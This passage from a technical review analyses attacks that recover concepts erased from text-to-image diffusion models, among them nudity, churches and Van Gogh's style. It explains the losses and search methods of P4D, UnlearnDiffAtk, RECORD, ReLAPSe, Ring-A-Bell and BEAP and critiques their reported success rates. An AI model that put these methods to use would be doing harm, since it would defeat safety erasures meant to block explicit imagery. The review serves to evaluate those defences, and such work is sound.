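| Parachute, AdvUnlearn | 0.2 | 46.6 | 35.6 |

Attacks limited to 64 tokens from a fixed vocabulary still achieve much of the recovery seen with learned vectors, which have about 59,000 adjustable numbers. That would be surprising if the learned vectors worked mainly by supplying the concept themselves. They may supply some of it, which would explain part of the gap between the two attacks, but real tokens are also harder to search, so the gap doesn't measure how much the vectors supply.

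A learned attack can fail even when the model still has the knowledge. AdvUnlearn edits only the text encoder, so the unchanged denoiser can still produce parachutes from the original encoder's output for "parachute". Yet Beerens and colleagues' learned attack succeeded only 46.6% of the time, compared with 84.0% for the original model with an ordinary prompt. This weakens any conclusion that gradient ascent removed the concepts it targeted.

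Restricting the search to real tokens doesn't completely remove the influence of the example images. RECORD uses noised pictures of the concept throughout its search for a prompt that makes the erased model's noise predictions match those of the original model when prompted for the concept. Only the finished tokens reach the erased model, which limits how much information from the pictures can be passed on, but 1,000 bits is enough for a decent verbal description.

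The source of the images matters too. In three attacks, a model that can generate the concept supplies images that help to choose an input for a model that supposedly can't. Beerens and colleagues had the original model generate 100 training images for their learned attack. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) trains its concept-inversion vector for the tench, a fish, on 30 images generated from a prompt that names it. *REFORGE* (2026) takes its reference images from other generators, including Stable Diffusion 2.1, and discards any that don't show the concept.

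*Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge* (2025) used no example images, only prompts written by a Llama model. These prompts succeeded up to 20% of the time against AC, while the plain target prompt scored 0%. But a language model can describe the concept in other words, so the image generator may have assembled it from parts.

That explanation is less plausible for the results in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), which reports that erased concepts reappeared under ordinary random initial noise, without any search for a better prompt or better noise. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) cites a study in which an erased concept came back after fine-tuning on unrelated data. The fine-tuning changed the weights, but if the data really was unrelated, it couldn't have taught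 the concept. Both results suggest that knowledge of the erased concepts survived in the models concerned, but they don't show how much of a learned vector's success depends on that knowledge.

### The missing baseline

To measure how much of an attack's success comes from teaching the concept anew, researchers would need a model trained from scratch on the original's data minus the concept. They would run the same attack on this model and the erased one, with the same example images, number of steps and learning rate. Suppose the attack produced churches in 60% of the erased model's images. Teaching could account for most of that success if the attack also produced churches in 50% of images from the model trained without them, but very little if it produced them in only 5%. It would be better to repeat the test with different numbers of examples and steps, because the erased model might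 need fewer to reach the same rate, which would also be evidence of surviving knowledge.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for a text-to-image model. One likely reason is that training a large generator from scratch takes so much computing. The data would also be hard to clean, because churches appear in the background of many photos whose captions don't mention them. Researchers would also have to decide what to do about the text encoder. CLIP was trained separately on captioned pictures, so even a denoiser trained without any images of churches would be guided by an encoder whose training data included them.

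The closest recent control comes from work on a different attack, which searches for initial noise that reproduces a given picture without any text. *TINA* (2026) called successful reconstruction "definitive proof that the visual knowledge persists". A few months later, an extended version, *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reported that this kind of inversion could produce a recognisable likeness even from a randomly initialised network, which has learned nothing. *TINA+* adds a penalty for noise paths whose overall magnitude falls far below that of normal diffusion, as the random network's did.

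The initial noise has as many numbers as the picture's latent, so it can encode the whole picture. Concept inversion's single vector is too small to do that, so it may well avoid this failure. The random network is also too weak a baseline, because it hasn't learned towers or stone walls that could be combined into a church. Even after ruling it out, researchers could still mistake a church assembled from such parts for evidence that the model retained the concept of a church.

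An easier check would use a concept that the original model could not have seen. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) did something similar with Sprigatito, a fictional cat-like creature. Prompting a model that had never trained on Sprigatito didn't produce a picture of it, but fine-tuning the denoiser on examples added it. The paper also scrambled the name in the captions, in case the model was drawing on "gatito", Spanish for a small cat. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so this doesn't show what a vector alone could do. Running concept inversion on an erased model for both an unseen creature and the erased concept, with the same budget, would show how well that model can learn something new from a vector. Pham and colleagues ran a similar test with film characters, but they used the original model and gave no count of the successes.

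## How do attacks that can read the erased model find prompts that recover a concept?

These attacks score a prompt using the erased model's noise predictions, then swap tokens until the score improves enough for the concept to reappear. Concept inversion scores its learned vector in much the same way, but these attacks produce hard prompts, which can contain only real tokens. The four attacks covered here (P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk, RECORD and ReLAPSe) use closely related scoring methods but quite different search methods.

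### From gradients to words

CLIP has about 49,000 tokens, so there are roughly $2.8\times10^{23}$ ways to fill five positions, far too many to try. The usual shortcut is the gradient, which shows how the error would change if each number in a token embedding rose slightly. Concept inversion uses the gradient to adjust an embedding in small steps that reduce the error, but a prompt search can't do this because a small step away from the embedding for "hill" lands on a vector that doesn't correspond to any word.

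Rounding to the nearest token after every step doesn't help much either. Suppose each embedding were a single number, with "hill" at 0 and "tower" at 1, and each step moved the value 0.2 towards "tower". Rounding would return it to 0 every time, so the search would never reach "tower".

P4D borrows a way round this from PEZ, an earlier method for writing prompts with gradients. The search keeps an unrounded vector $v$ for each position alongside $\hat v$, the nearest real token embedding. It measures the error and its gradient at the real token but applies the step to the unrounded vector:

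$$v\leftarrow v-\gamma\,\nabla_{\hat v}\mathcal{L}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the error and $\gamma$ is the learning rate. In the example, $v$ now moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where the nearest token changes from "hill" to "tower". The method is approximate because the gradient only describes tiny moves around the current token. The next real token may be far away, so a swap can increase the error.

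### P4D: imitating the original model

Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting4Debugging*, search for a prompt that makes the erased model predict the same noise as the original model. For a church, P4D works like this:

1. The original model generates a picture from an ordinary prompt, such as "a church on a hill".
2. The attack compresses that picture to a latent and mixes in noise, at a level set by a random step $t$.
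3. The original model predicts the noise with the ordinary prompt as its guide. The erased model predicts it with the candidate prompt.
4. The attack measures the difference between the two predictions and updates the candidate's tokens.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{P4D}}=\left\lVert\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c',t)\right\rVert_2^2$$

where $\theta^*$ and $\theta$ are the weights of the original and erased models, $c$ is the encoded ordinary prompt and $c'$ is the encoded candidate. If the two models agreed at every step from the same starting noise, they would draw the same picture. Chin and colleagues run 3,000 updates. Every 50 updates they generate a picture from the current candidate, and they keep the prompt whose picture most resembles the original model's.

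P4D has two variants. P4D-N discards the ordinary prompt and starts from $N$ random tokens, 16 by default. P4D-K keeps the ordinary prompt and inserts an adjustable token after every $K$ tokens, three by default. The resulting prompt stays partly readable, and longer prompts get more adjustable tokens.

To test the attack on nudity, Chin and colleagues kept only the I2P prompts that produced nudity in the original model but not in the erased one. For ESD this left 361 of 854 prompts, and the success rate without an attack was zero by construction. An attack succeeded if any of three images triggered the detector. P4D-N succeeded on 50.65% of prompts and P4D-K on 47.19%. Counting a prompt if either variant worked raises the success rate to 66.58%, but gives the attacker two searches per prompt. P4D also worked on SLD and NP, and did so more often when the researchers switched off the safeguard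 during the search.

Sixteen random tokens, chosen without any search, succeeded on only 0.95% of prompts, so luck explains almost none of P4D-N's result. But inserting random tokens into the ordinary prompt succeeded on 14.13%, and shuffling the prompt's words succeeded on 11.36%, so some of ESD's weak spots could evidently be found without optimisation.

Letting the search keep its unrounded vectors cut the success rate on ESD from 50.65% to 13.32% for the $N$ variant. This is surprising because every real token is also a permitted vector, so the best unrounded prompt must score at least as well on the loss as the best hard prompt. Either the search failed to find that prompt, or a lower loss did not reliably produce the concept. The low success rate therefore isn't evidence that learned vectors are a weaker attack in principle, and concept inversion's results on ESD suggest that they aren't.

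### UnlearnDiffAtk: using the erased model as a classifier

UnlearnDiffAtk, the attack of Zhang and colleagues, doesn't need the original model's predictions. It relies on a diffusion model's ability to classify pictures. To tell whether a picture shows a church or a parachute, one can add noise to it and check which word helps the model predict that noise better.

Write $E(c)$ for the average denoising error on a picture $x$ when $c$ is the prompt:

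$$E(c)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

A low error means that the model considers the picture likely given the prompt. More exactly, Zhang and colleagues take the likelihood $p(x\mid c)$ to be proportional to $e^{-E(c)}$. If every prompt is equally probable beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(c_i\mid x)=\frac{e^{-E(c_i)}}{\sum_j e^{-E(c_j)}}$$

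The attack takes a target picture that shows the erased concept and looks for the prompt $c'$ that this classifier would most confidently assign to it. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{-E(c')}$ gives

$$p(c'\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{E(c')}\sum_{j} e^{-E(c_j)}}$$

where the sum now runs over the rival prompts only. Their errors don't depend on $c'$. Whatever the rivals are, then, the probability rises exactly when $E(c')$ falls, and the attack can ignore them:

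$$\min_{c'}\ E(c')$$

Zhang and colleagues derive this objective less directly. They use Jensen's inequality to bound each term in the sum from above, then show in an appendix that the simplification is exact when there is only one rival. The factoring above makes the bound unnecessary for any fixed set of rivals.

A toy example with invented numbers shows the calculation. Suppose the latent for a picture of a church has only two numbers, and the attacker adds the noise (1.0, −1.0) to it. The erased model then predicts the noise under each of three candidate prompts.

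| Candidate | Predicted noise | Squared error, $E$ | $e^{-E}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.0, 0.0) | 2.0 | 0.135 | 14% |
| B | (0.4, −0.2) | 1.0 | 0.368 | 39% |
| C | (0.2, −0.6) | 0.8 | 0.449 | 47% |

For candidate B, the error is $(1.0-0.4)^2+(-1.0+0.2)^2=1.0$. Candidate C has the lowest error, so the attacker picks it. Adding a fourth candidate would change all the probabilities but leave A, B and C in the same order, so the attacker only needs the column of errors. A real attack averages each candidate's error over many noise samples and steps.

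The objective is the same as concept inversion's, except that the input must consist of real tokens and there is only one example picture. The attacker no longer needs the original model, because the target is now the noise itself, which the attacker added and therefore knows.

The attacker still needs a picture of the concept, which in the main experiments came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the original model. When Zhang and colleagues used pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 instead, the success rate on ESD fell only slightly for nudity, from 76.05% to 73.94%, and stayed at 60% for churches. They also show examples of successful attacks with pictures from the internet.

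### Does leaving out the original model cost anything?

The two teams disagree about whether using the original model as well as the erased one improves an attack. As a baseline, Chin and colleagues adapted PEZ to minimise the plain denoising error on the erased model, which is very nearly the UnlearnDiffAtk objective. This baseline succeeded on 26.59% of the ESD nudity prompts, about half P4D-N's rate, and they concluded that information from both models helps. Zhang and colleagues, however, found UnlearnDiffAtk slightly more successful than P4D.

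The objectives have more in common than this dispute suggests. Let $m$ be the average of all the noise samples that could have produced a given noisy latent, taken over every picture that fits the prompt "church". Averaged over many such pictures, the denoising error splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c',t)\rVert_2^2=\mathbb{E}\lVert\epsilon-m\rVert_2^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert m-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c',t)\rVert_2^2$$

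The candidate prompt affects only the last term. If the original model had learned its task perfectly, it would predict exactly $m$, and the last term would be P4D's loss. With enough pictures, the same prompts would then score best under both attacks.

With only one picture, the two targets may lead to different prompts. The known noise depends on the details of that picture, so a candidate prompt can lower the error by matching the colour of the sky or the framing. P4D's target depends less on such details, because the original model's prediction reflects churches in general. This may be why the plain error did badly as a PEZ baseline, which had to write a whole prompt from scratch. UnlearnDiffAtk keeps the ordinary prompt, so it has less to search for.

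### What the nudity results measured

Zhang and colleagues tested 142 I2P nudity prompts, using five added tokens and 40 rounds of search. They measured the time per prompt on a single RTX A6000 graphics card.

| Attack on ESD | Success rate, % | Prompts, of 142 | Minutes per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20.42 | 29 | – |
| Random tokens, 40 tries | 57.75 | 82 | – |
| P4D | 69.71 | 99 | 34.70 |
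| UnlearnDiffAtk | 76.05 | 108 | 26.29 |

UnlearnDiffAtk beats P4D by nine prompts, a gap that chance could easily produce. The comparison also used UnlearnDiffAtk's best settings. Zhang and colleagues tried four positions and seven lengths for the added tokens, and UnlearnDiffAtk scored highest with the default of five tokens at the front. P4D's own score rose to 73.24%, or 104 prompts, at another length. On I2P's violence and illegal-activity prompts, the two attacks were within a percentage point of each other on ESD. UnlearnDiffAtk's speed is a firmer advantage, since a full run over the 142 prompts takes about 62 hours, compared with 82 for P4D.

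Of the 113 prompts that had failed unaltered, 53 succeeded after repeated attempts with random tokens placed in front, and 79 succeeded with UnlearnDiffAtk. If both counts follow the same rule, random tokens could achieve about two-thirds of the attack's gain, and optimisation contributed only the remaining third of the rise in success rate from 20.42% to 76.05%.

A search of 40 rounds can produce 40 different prompts, and Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the rule for success counted nudity detected in any of the resulting pictures or only in the last one. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, counting any picture would give a success rate of 55% after 40 attempts, while counting only the last would give 2%. The strong result for random tokens is hard to explain unless the rule gave some credit for repeated tries. Chin and colleagues tried each set of random insertions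 only once, with three images, and got a success rate of 14.13%.

### RECORD: checking each swap

RECORD, the 64-token attack of Beerens and colleagues, uses P4D's loss but searches by coordinate descent, which means improving one position at a time while holding the others still. It begins with random tokens and goes through the positions in random order. At each position it does the following:

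1. Put 64 random tokens into the position, one after another, and calculate the gradient of the loss for each. The average gradient gives a rough slope across the embedding space.
2. Use this slope to estimate the effect of every token in the vocabulary. One multiplication of the embedding table by the average gradient is enough.
3. Shortlist the 64 most promising tokens and measure the actual loss with each one in place.
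4. Take the best of them and compare it with the current token on a fixed reference set of noised pictures. Replace the current token only if the loss falls.

The search makes 20 passes over the prompt, visiting positions 1,280 times in total. This takes around 82,000 gradient calculations and as many exact checks of shortlisted tokens. P4D makes far fewer updates, at 3,000.

RECORD doesn't keep unrounded vectors. It uses the gradient only to pick candidate tokens and measures the loss for each one before adopting it, so a bad approximation wastes time but can't make the prompt worse on the reference set. Every accepted swap lowers the loss on that set, so the search can't return to an earlier prompt. Beerens and colleagues say the search is guaranteed to reach a prompt that no single swap can improve, although 20 passes with 64 candidates each may not be enough to get there.

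They also argue that earlier attacks succeed only in a highly restrictive scenario, with each prompt tied to one fixed seed. Zhang and colleagues do test their attack this way. Every I2P prompt comes with a seed and a guidance scale, and the attacked prompt keeps both. The seed doesn't affect the denoising error, because the attack adds fresh noise to the target picture, but it does affect the image the researchers generate to check whether the prompt worked. A successful attack therefore shows that the new tokens recover the concept from one particular pattern of initial noise, and the same tokens might fail from most others.

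Whether this is a fault depends on the attacker. Someone running an erased model at home can choose the seed and needs only one success. On a web service that picks the seed, the prompt has to work from noise the attacker doesn't control. A prompt that works across many seeds is also better evidence that its tokens convey the concept, and don't just raise one composition's score above a detector's threshold.

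Beerens and colleagues therefore calculate success as a share of 500 generated images. For ESD models, each with one concept erased, the percentages are:

| Erased concept | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | RECORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 3.4 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 64.0 |
| Church | 20.2 | 24.6 | 4.8 | 75.2 |
| Garbage truck | 6.2 | 18.8 | 3.8 | 38.8 |
| Parachute | 0.8 | 11.6 | 2.4 | 44.6 |
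| Nudity | 49.2 | 37.6 | 19.2 | 70.6 |

UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on churches was 60% in the study by Zhang and colleagues but is 4.8% here, which is lower than the unaltered prompt's rate. Both figures could be right, because a prompt that works from one seed in twenty can still look successful if the test fixes the seed and allows many attempts.

Prompt length also differed. Beerens and colleagues gave every attack 64 tokens to fill, but UnlearnDiffAtk was built to add three to five tokens to a prompt that already names the concept. In this test, only its first few tokens began as the target prompt, and Beerens and colleagues report that it got no significant results without that help. On three of the five concepts it did worse than the plain prompt, so an attacker would just use the plain prompt instead. The comparison shows that RECORD is much better at writing a long prompt from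 scratch, but it didn't test how UnlearnDiffAtk's usual short additions would do across 500 seeds.

The claim that RECORD beats earlier attacks tenfold holds for Van Gogh's style on ESD but not in general. For nudity on ESD, it scored less than twice as high as P4D and 1.4 times as high as no attack. It also failed on some models. On EraseDiff, which also fine-tunes the denoiser, RECORD produced nudity in 2.4% of images, compared with 7.0% for the unaltered prompt. Beerens and colleagues nevertheless describe all the erased models they tested as vulnerable.

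### ReLAPSe: training a language model to write the prompts

The attacks described so far treat a prompt as a row of slots to fill, and their losses don't favour readable text. *ReLAPSe* (Kolton, Marzol and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write the whole prompt. It starts with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion weights, and trains it by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

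The score again comes from the erased model. ReLAPSe adds noise to a target picture at 12 different steps and measures how much better the erased model predicts that noise with the new prompt $y$ than with an empty one:

$$R(y)=\frac{1}{12}\sum_{k=1}^{12}\left(\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_{t_k},\varnothing,t_k)\rVert_2^2-\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_{t_k},y,t_k)\rVert_2^2\right)$$

The language model writes eight prompts at a time. The training method, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each prompt's reward with the others in its group:

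$$\hat A_i=\frac{R(y_i)-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

The update makes prompts with a positive $\hat A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. In the toy example, suppose that the empty prompt has an error of 1.8. Candidates A, B and C then have rewards of −0.2, 0.8 and 1.0, and the comparison gives them $\hat A_i$ values of about −1.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The update therefore steers the language model away from prompts like A and towards prompts like B and C.

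The comparison with the empty prompt, which Kolton and colleagues emphasise, should have no effect on these values. If all the prompts in a group are scored on the same picture, noise and steps, the empty-prompt error adds the same amount to every reward, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. That leaves the ordinary denoising error, so ReLAPSe trains on essentially the same quantity that UnlearnDiffAtk minimises, and its novelty is in how it searches for prompts.

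One practical benefit is that ReLAPSe needs no gradients from the image generator. It has to read the noise predictions, which a web service wouldn't reveal, but it never traces an error back through the denoiser and the text encoder. (Kolton and colleagues say that P4D lacks direct feedback from the diffusion process. This is a mistake, since P4D's loss consists entirely of noise predictions.)

ReLAPSe-S trains the language model on one target picture for up to 1,000 steps and stops as soon as a prompt brings the concept back. ReLAPSe-M trains one language model on the whole set of pictures for 25 to 50 passes, which can then write new prompts without further searching. On ESD with nudity erased, ReLAPSe-S succeeded on every prompt and ReLAPSe-M on 95.77%. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 73.24%, a figure that Kolton and colleagues took from another study.

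These rates are generous because Kolton and colleagues sample several prompts for each test case and count a success if any of them works. They don't say how many they sample. ReLAPSe-S can also write up to 8,000 prompts for one picture during training, stopping when it detects a success, while UnlearnDiffAtk gets 40 rounds. Given how random tokens performed on the same kind of test, the obvious control is an untrained Qwen with the same number of attempts. The results tables don't include one, so it is impossible to say how much of the gain comes from the reinforcement learning.

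| Attack | What it reads from the erased model | What else it needs | Reported effort | The resulting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4D | Noise predictions and gradients | The original model | 3,000 updates; 34.70 minutes per prompt on an A6000 | 16 odd tokens, or the ordinary prompt with odd tokens inserted |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Noise predictions and gradients | One picture of the concept | 40 rounds; 26.29 minutes per prompt on an A6000 | The ordinary prompt after three to five odd tokens |
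| RECORD | Noise predictions and gradients | The original model and pictures of the concept | 20 passes over 64 tokens on an H100 | 64 tokens with nothing to keep them readable |
| ReLAPSe-S | Noise predictions | A picture, its prompt and a language model | Up to 1,000 training steps per picture on an A100 | Mostly fluent English |
| ReLAPSe-M | Noise predictions | A set of pictures with prompts and a language model | 25 to 50 passes over the set on an A100, then no search | Mostly fluent English, sometimes with stray formatting tags |

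Only the P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk times come from the same machine. Kolton and colleagues call their method efficient and nearly real-time, but they give no running times for either version. Their description can only apply to ReLAPSe-M after training, and they acknowledge that the initial training takes a long time.

ReLAPSe's prompts are readable, and many of them still name the erased concept. For an ESD model with the tench erased, ReLAPSe-S turned a short prompt about a tench under a log into "Tench fish stealthily hiding under a large wooden log in a murky pond". The printed examples for churches and Van Gogh's style also keep the names, adding spires and stonework to the church prompts and cypress trees or sunflowers to the Van Gogh prompts. Someone who only wanted a more detailed picture might write the same thing. In these cases, ESD failed to suppress the concept's own name once the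 prompt included enough description.

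## Can recovery prompts be built without seeing the erased model?

Recovery prompts can be built without seeing the erased model if the attacker has a copy of its text encoder or can submit prompts and look at the pictures. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) starts with a white-box loss much like P4D's, then replaces it with one that leaves out the denoiser and needs only the text encoder. The search runs offline, so an attacker can finish the prompts before sending anything to the erased model.

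### Turning a concept into a vector

Ring-A-Bell starts with pairs of prompts that are alike except for the concept, such as "a church on a hill" and "a house on a hill". The text encoder, $f$, encodes both, and subtracting one result from the other leaves roughly what the church contributed. Averaging over $N$ pairs gives the concept vector:

$$\hat c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(P_i^{+})-f(P_i^{-})\right]$$

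Here $P_i^{+}$ is the prompt with the concept and $P_i^{-}$ is the one without it. Each difference also depends a little on the rest of the prompt, and averaging cancels some of this dependence.

Suppose the encoder output only two values, one for how rural a scene is and one for how church-like it is. In this invented example, the encoder maps the two hill prompts to (0.6, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.1), a difference of (0.1, 0.8). It maps a second pair, set in the snow, to (0.2, 1.0) and (0.3, 0.2), a difference of (−0.1, 0.8). The average difference is (0.0, 0.8), because the rural differences cancel and the church difference remains.

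The attack then adds this vector, multiplied by a strength factor $\eta$, to the encoding of an ordinary prompt $P$:

$$\tilde P=f(P)+\eta\,\hat c$$

If "a village at dusk" has the encoding (0.7, 0.3) and $\eta$ is 1.5, the target is (0.7, 1.5). The rural value stays the same, but the church value is now well above the 0.9 and 1.0 of the prompts that included a church.

An attacker can't type that target, so the last step looks for $K$ real tokens whose encoding comes closest to it:

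$$\min_{\hat P\in S^K}\left\lVert f(\hat P)-\tilde P\right\rVert_2^2$$

$S$ is the vocabulary. Three candidates for the village prompt might compare like this:

| Candidate | Encoding | Squared distance from (0.7, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| village dusk lane | (0.8, 0.4) | 1.22 |
| cathedral cathedral altar | (0.1, 1.6) | 0.37 |
| steeple village bells | (0.6, 1.3) | 0.05 |

The candidate with two cathedrals is the most church-like but loses the village, so it scores worse than the one with the steeple.

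Hsu and colleagues search with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of prompts together. It starts with 200 random prompts and scores each by its distance from the target. Prompts that score well become parents. Crossover combines parts of two parents, so "steeple village bells" and "village dusk lane" could produce "steeple village lane". Mutation then replaces some tokens at random. This continues for 3,000 generations. The algorithm needs no gradients, and it generates no images because every score comes from the text encoder.

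### Results on nudity

The main test used 95 prompts that the I2P dataset links to nudity more than half the time. Hsu and colleagues rewrote each one as 16 tokens with strength $\eta=3$, generated one image per prompt, and checked it for nudity with NudeNet. On ESD, the success rate rose from 12.63% to 35.79%. It reached 55.79% when a prompt counted as successful if any of three combinations of length and strength worked, though this gives the attacker three tries. On SLD-Max, the single setting raised the rate from 2.11% to 42.11%.

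QF-Attack, an earlier attack that also uses only the encoder, reached 6.32% on ESD, about half the rate of the unaltered prompts. It adds just five characters, so it could change the prompt much less.

The original model's rate also rose, from 52.63% to 93.68%. Few I2P prompts ask for nudity outright, while many of Ring-A-Bell's prompts contain explicit words for it. The attack therefore strengthens the request and also gets around the erasure, and its ASR reflects both effects.

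### Correcting for a stronger request

One way to separate them is to assume that the erasure blocks the same share of strong requests as of weak ones. The success rate to expect from the stronger request alone is then

$$\text{expected ASR}=\text{no-attack rate}\times\frac{\text{original model's ASR}}{\text{original model's no-attack rate}}$$

For ESD this is $12.63\times 93.68/52.63$, or about 22%. The rise from 12.63% to 22% is what a stronger request would achieve, and the rise from there to 35.79% is evidence of evasion. The same calculation for the other models gives very different verdicts (all figures are percentages, and the expected rates are calculated from the published ones):

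| Model | No attack | Expected from a stronger request | Ring-A-Bell | Any of three settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.63 | – | 93.68 | 97.89 |
| ESD | 12.63 | 22 | 35.79 | 55.79 |
| SLD-Max | 2.11 | 4 | 42.11 | 57.89 |
| SLD-Strong | 12.63 | 22 | 61.05 | 86.32 |
| SLD-Medium | 30.53 | 54 | 91.58 | 100 |
| NP | 4.21 | 7 | 34.74 | 49.47 |
| FMN | 37.89 | 67 | 68.42 | 94.74 |
| AC | 58.95 | over 100 | 89.47 | 96.84 |

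The stronger request accounts for nearly all of the 30-point rise in FMN's rate, but only a little of the rise in SLD-Max's. The AC model produced nudity more often than the original model even before any attack, so there was no erasure for an attack to undo.

The assumption behind the formula could be wrong. Perhaps ESD blocks only weak requests and a strong enough one gets past it, in which case strength would explain more than the formula allows. For another purpose, Hsu and colleagues repeated the token search with PEZ, the gradient method that P4D adapts. PEZ's prompts worked on the original model exactly as often as the genetic algorithm's, 93.68% of the time, but on ESD they succeeded only 11.58% of the time, slightly less than the unaltered prompts. A stronger request was evidently not enough to get past ESD, so the genetic algorithm's prompts must have had some other advantage. This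 isn't conclusive, because with both sets close to 100% on the original model, a difference in strength could go unnoticed. PEZ also did better than the genetic algorithm on NP, succeeding 56.84% of the time compared with 34.74%.

The attack looks weaker on violence. On 250 prompts, the original model's rate rose from 60.4% to 96.4%, and ESD's rose from 42.4% to 54.0%. ESD's expected rate was 68%, so the attack did worse than a stronger request alone should have.

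### Prompt length and the number of pairs

For nudity on ESD, Ring-A-Bell succeeded on 14.74% of prompts with eight tokens, 35.79% with 16, 29.47% with 38 and 20% with 77, the encoder's maximum. The success rate may fall after 16 tokens because the same search has far more combinations to cover in a longer prompt. But 77 tokens worked best for violence, so that can't be the whole explanation.

The headline result uses the best of these four lengths, which an attacker could identify only by trying prompts on an erased model. Someone without access to one might just as easily have picked 77 tokens and got 20%. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* later tests defences by running Ring-A-Bell on the same 95 prompts with 75 tokens, which is close to the longest and weaker setting. Resistance to that version may be weak evidence of resistance to the 16-token one.

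Using more pairs did not always recover more of the erased concept. With 10, 30 and 50 pairs, the nudity rate was 25.26%, 24.21% and 35.79% on ESD, and 24.21%, 37.89% and 42.11% on SLD-Max. For violence on ESD, the rate rose from 57.2% with 10 pairs to 66.0% with 20, then fell to 54.0% with 30. The first 20 pairs were all about blood, which the Q16 detector flags more readily than the firearms and robbery introduced in the last ten. A concept vector depends on which examples are averaged, and a broad concept like violence may not have a single direction that suits every detector.

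### Why a copy of the encoder can be enough

Most erasure methods, including ESD, UCE and FMN, don't change the text encoder, so any string of tokens gives the same vectors in the erased model as in the original. An attacker with a public copy of CLIP can therefore compute exactly what the erased denoiser will receive, but doesn't know what it will output.

The attack assumes that erasure covers the concept's name but not much of the prompt embedding space around it. This assumption has a decent chance of being correct if *Rethinking the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure and a New Method* (2025) is right that weaknesses are pervasive in that space in erased models.

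If the encoder has changed, the attacker is aiming at the wrong target, since the tokens that came closest under the old encoder may now produce quite different vectors. AdvUnlearn, which edits the encoder, gives some idea of what happens. Yook, Jhun and colleagues (2025), in *ZIUM*, retested Ring-A-Bell on it and on ESD, and got these success rates:

| Concept and erasure method | No attack | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk |
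|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, ESD | 21.1 | 49.2 | 80.2 |
| Nudity, AdvUnlearn | 21.1 | 2.8 | 21.1 |
| Van Gogh, ESD | 2.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 |
| Van Gogh, AdvUnlearn | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Church, ESD | 14.0 | 2.0 | 66.0 |
| Church, AdvUnlearn | 6.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Parachute, ESD | 4.0 | 6.0 | 48.0 |
| Parachute, AdvUnlearn | 14.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 |

Ring-A-Bell did worse than no attack on every AdvUnlearn model. But UnlearnDiffAtk, which has access to the edited encoder, barely did better than no attack on these models. AdvUnlearn's resistance may therefore come more from its adversarial training than from Ring-A-Bell's outdated encoder.

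The ESD rows are just as much of a problem for Ring-A-Bell, because it had the right encoder there. It more than doubled the nudity rate but did worse than the plain prompts on churches and Van Gogh. This is probably because the plain prompts in those tests already name the concept. Adding the concept vector then contributes little, and replacing a readable prompt with an approximate string of tokens loses detail. Hsu and colleagues support their own claims about Van Gogh's style and cars only with sample pictures.

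Over all 19 combinations of concept and model that Yook and colleagues tested, Ring-A-Bell averaged 30.2%, compared with 33.4% for no attack. Its 1.4% on SLD with nudity is hard to reconcile with the original study, in which Hsu and colleagues report between 42.11% and 91.58% depending on SLD's strength. Both teams used the official code, so the difference may lie in the settings. A defence that beats Ring-A-Bell in one study may have been tested against a much weaker version than the original paper's.

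An attacker may also not know which text encoder the model uses, or the model may use a different kind from the one the attack was built for. Flux relies heavily on T5, a text encoder that, unlike CLIP, was not trained on images. There is no particular reason to expect a prompt fitted to CLIP's encoding to work with T5. Consistent with this, *Erased, But Not Forgotten* found that attacks built for Stable Diffusion lose much of their effect on Flux.

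### Searching with queries alone

The alternative is to learn from the model's images. *DiffZOO* (2024) proposes a purely query-based attack using zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates a gradient by comparing the results of slightly different inputs. In *Erased but Exploitable*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model write the prompts for their attack, BEAP. They assume that the attacker knows which concept was erased, can submit up to 100 prompts per test case, and sees only the images that come back.

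1. The attacker builds a concept vector from paired prompts, as in Ring-A-Bell, with any public CLIP encoder. BEAP compares it with the words in a fixed list, such as the Oxford 3000, and keeps the 20 closest as hints.
2. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, receives the hints and an initial prompt. It writes ten descriptions of the concept that avoid its name.
3. The erased model draws all ten. Separate programs score each picture for the presence of the concept, its match to the initial prompt, and its visual quality.
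4. BEAP picks three of the ten at random, favouring those that match the initial prompt best, and returns them to the language model with their scores. The language model writes ten more.
5. The search stops when one picture passes all three thresholds, or after ten rounds.

Komaei Koma and colleagues tested BEAP on the 200 I2P prompts most strongly associated with nudity. The erasure methods MACE and SPM both add small trainable components to the denoiser. The team scored the attack with a second detector, OpenNSFW2, because the first had guided the attack. In the final column, a picture must also pass the thresholds for matching and quality.

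| Erasure method | No attack | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | BEAP without hints | BEAP | BEAP, with match and quality |
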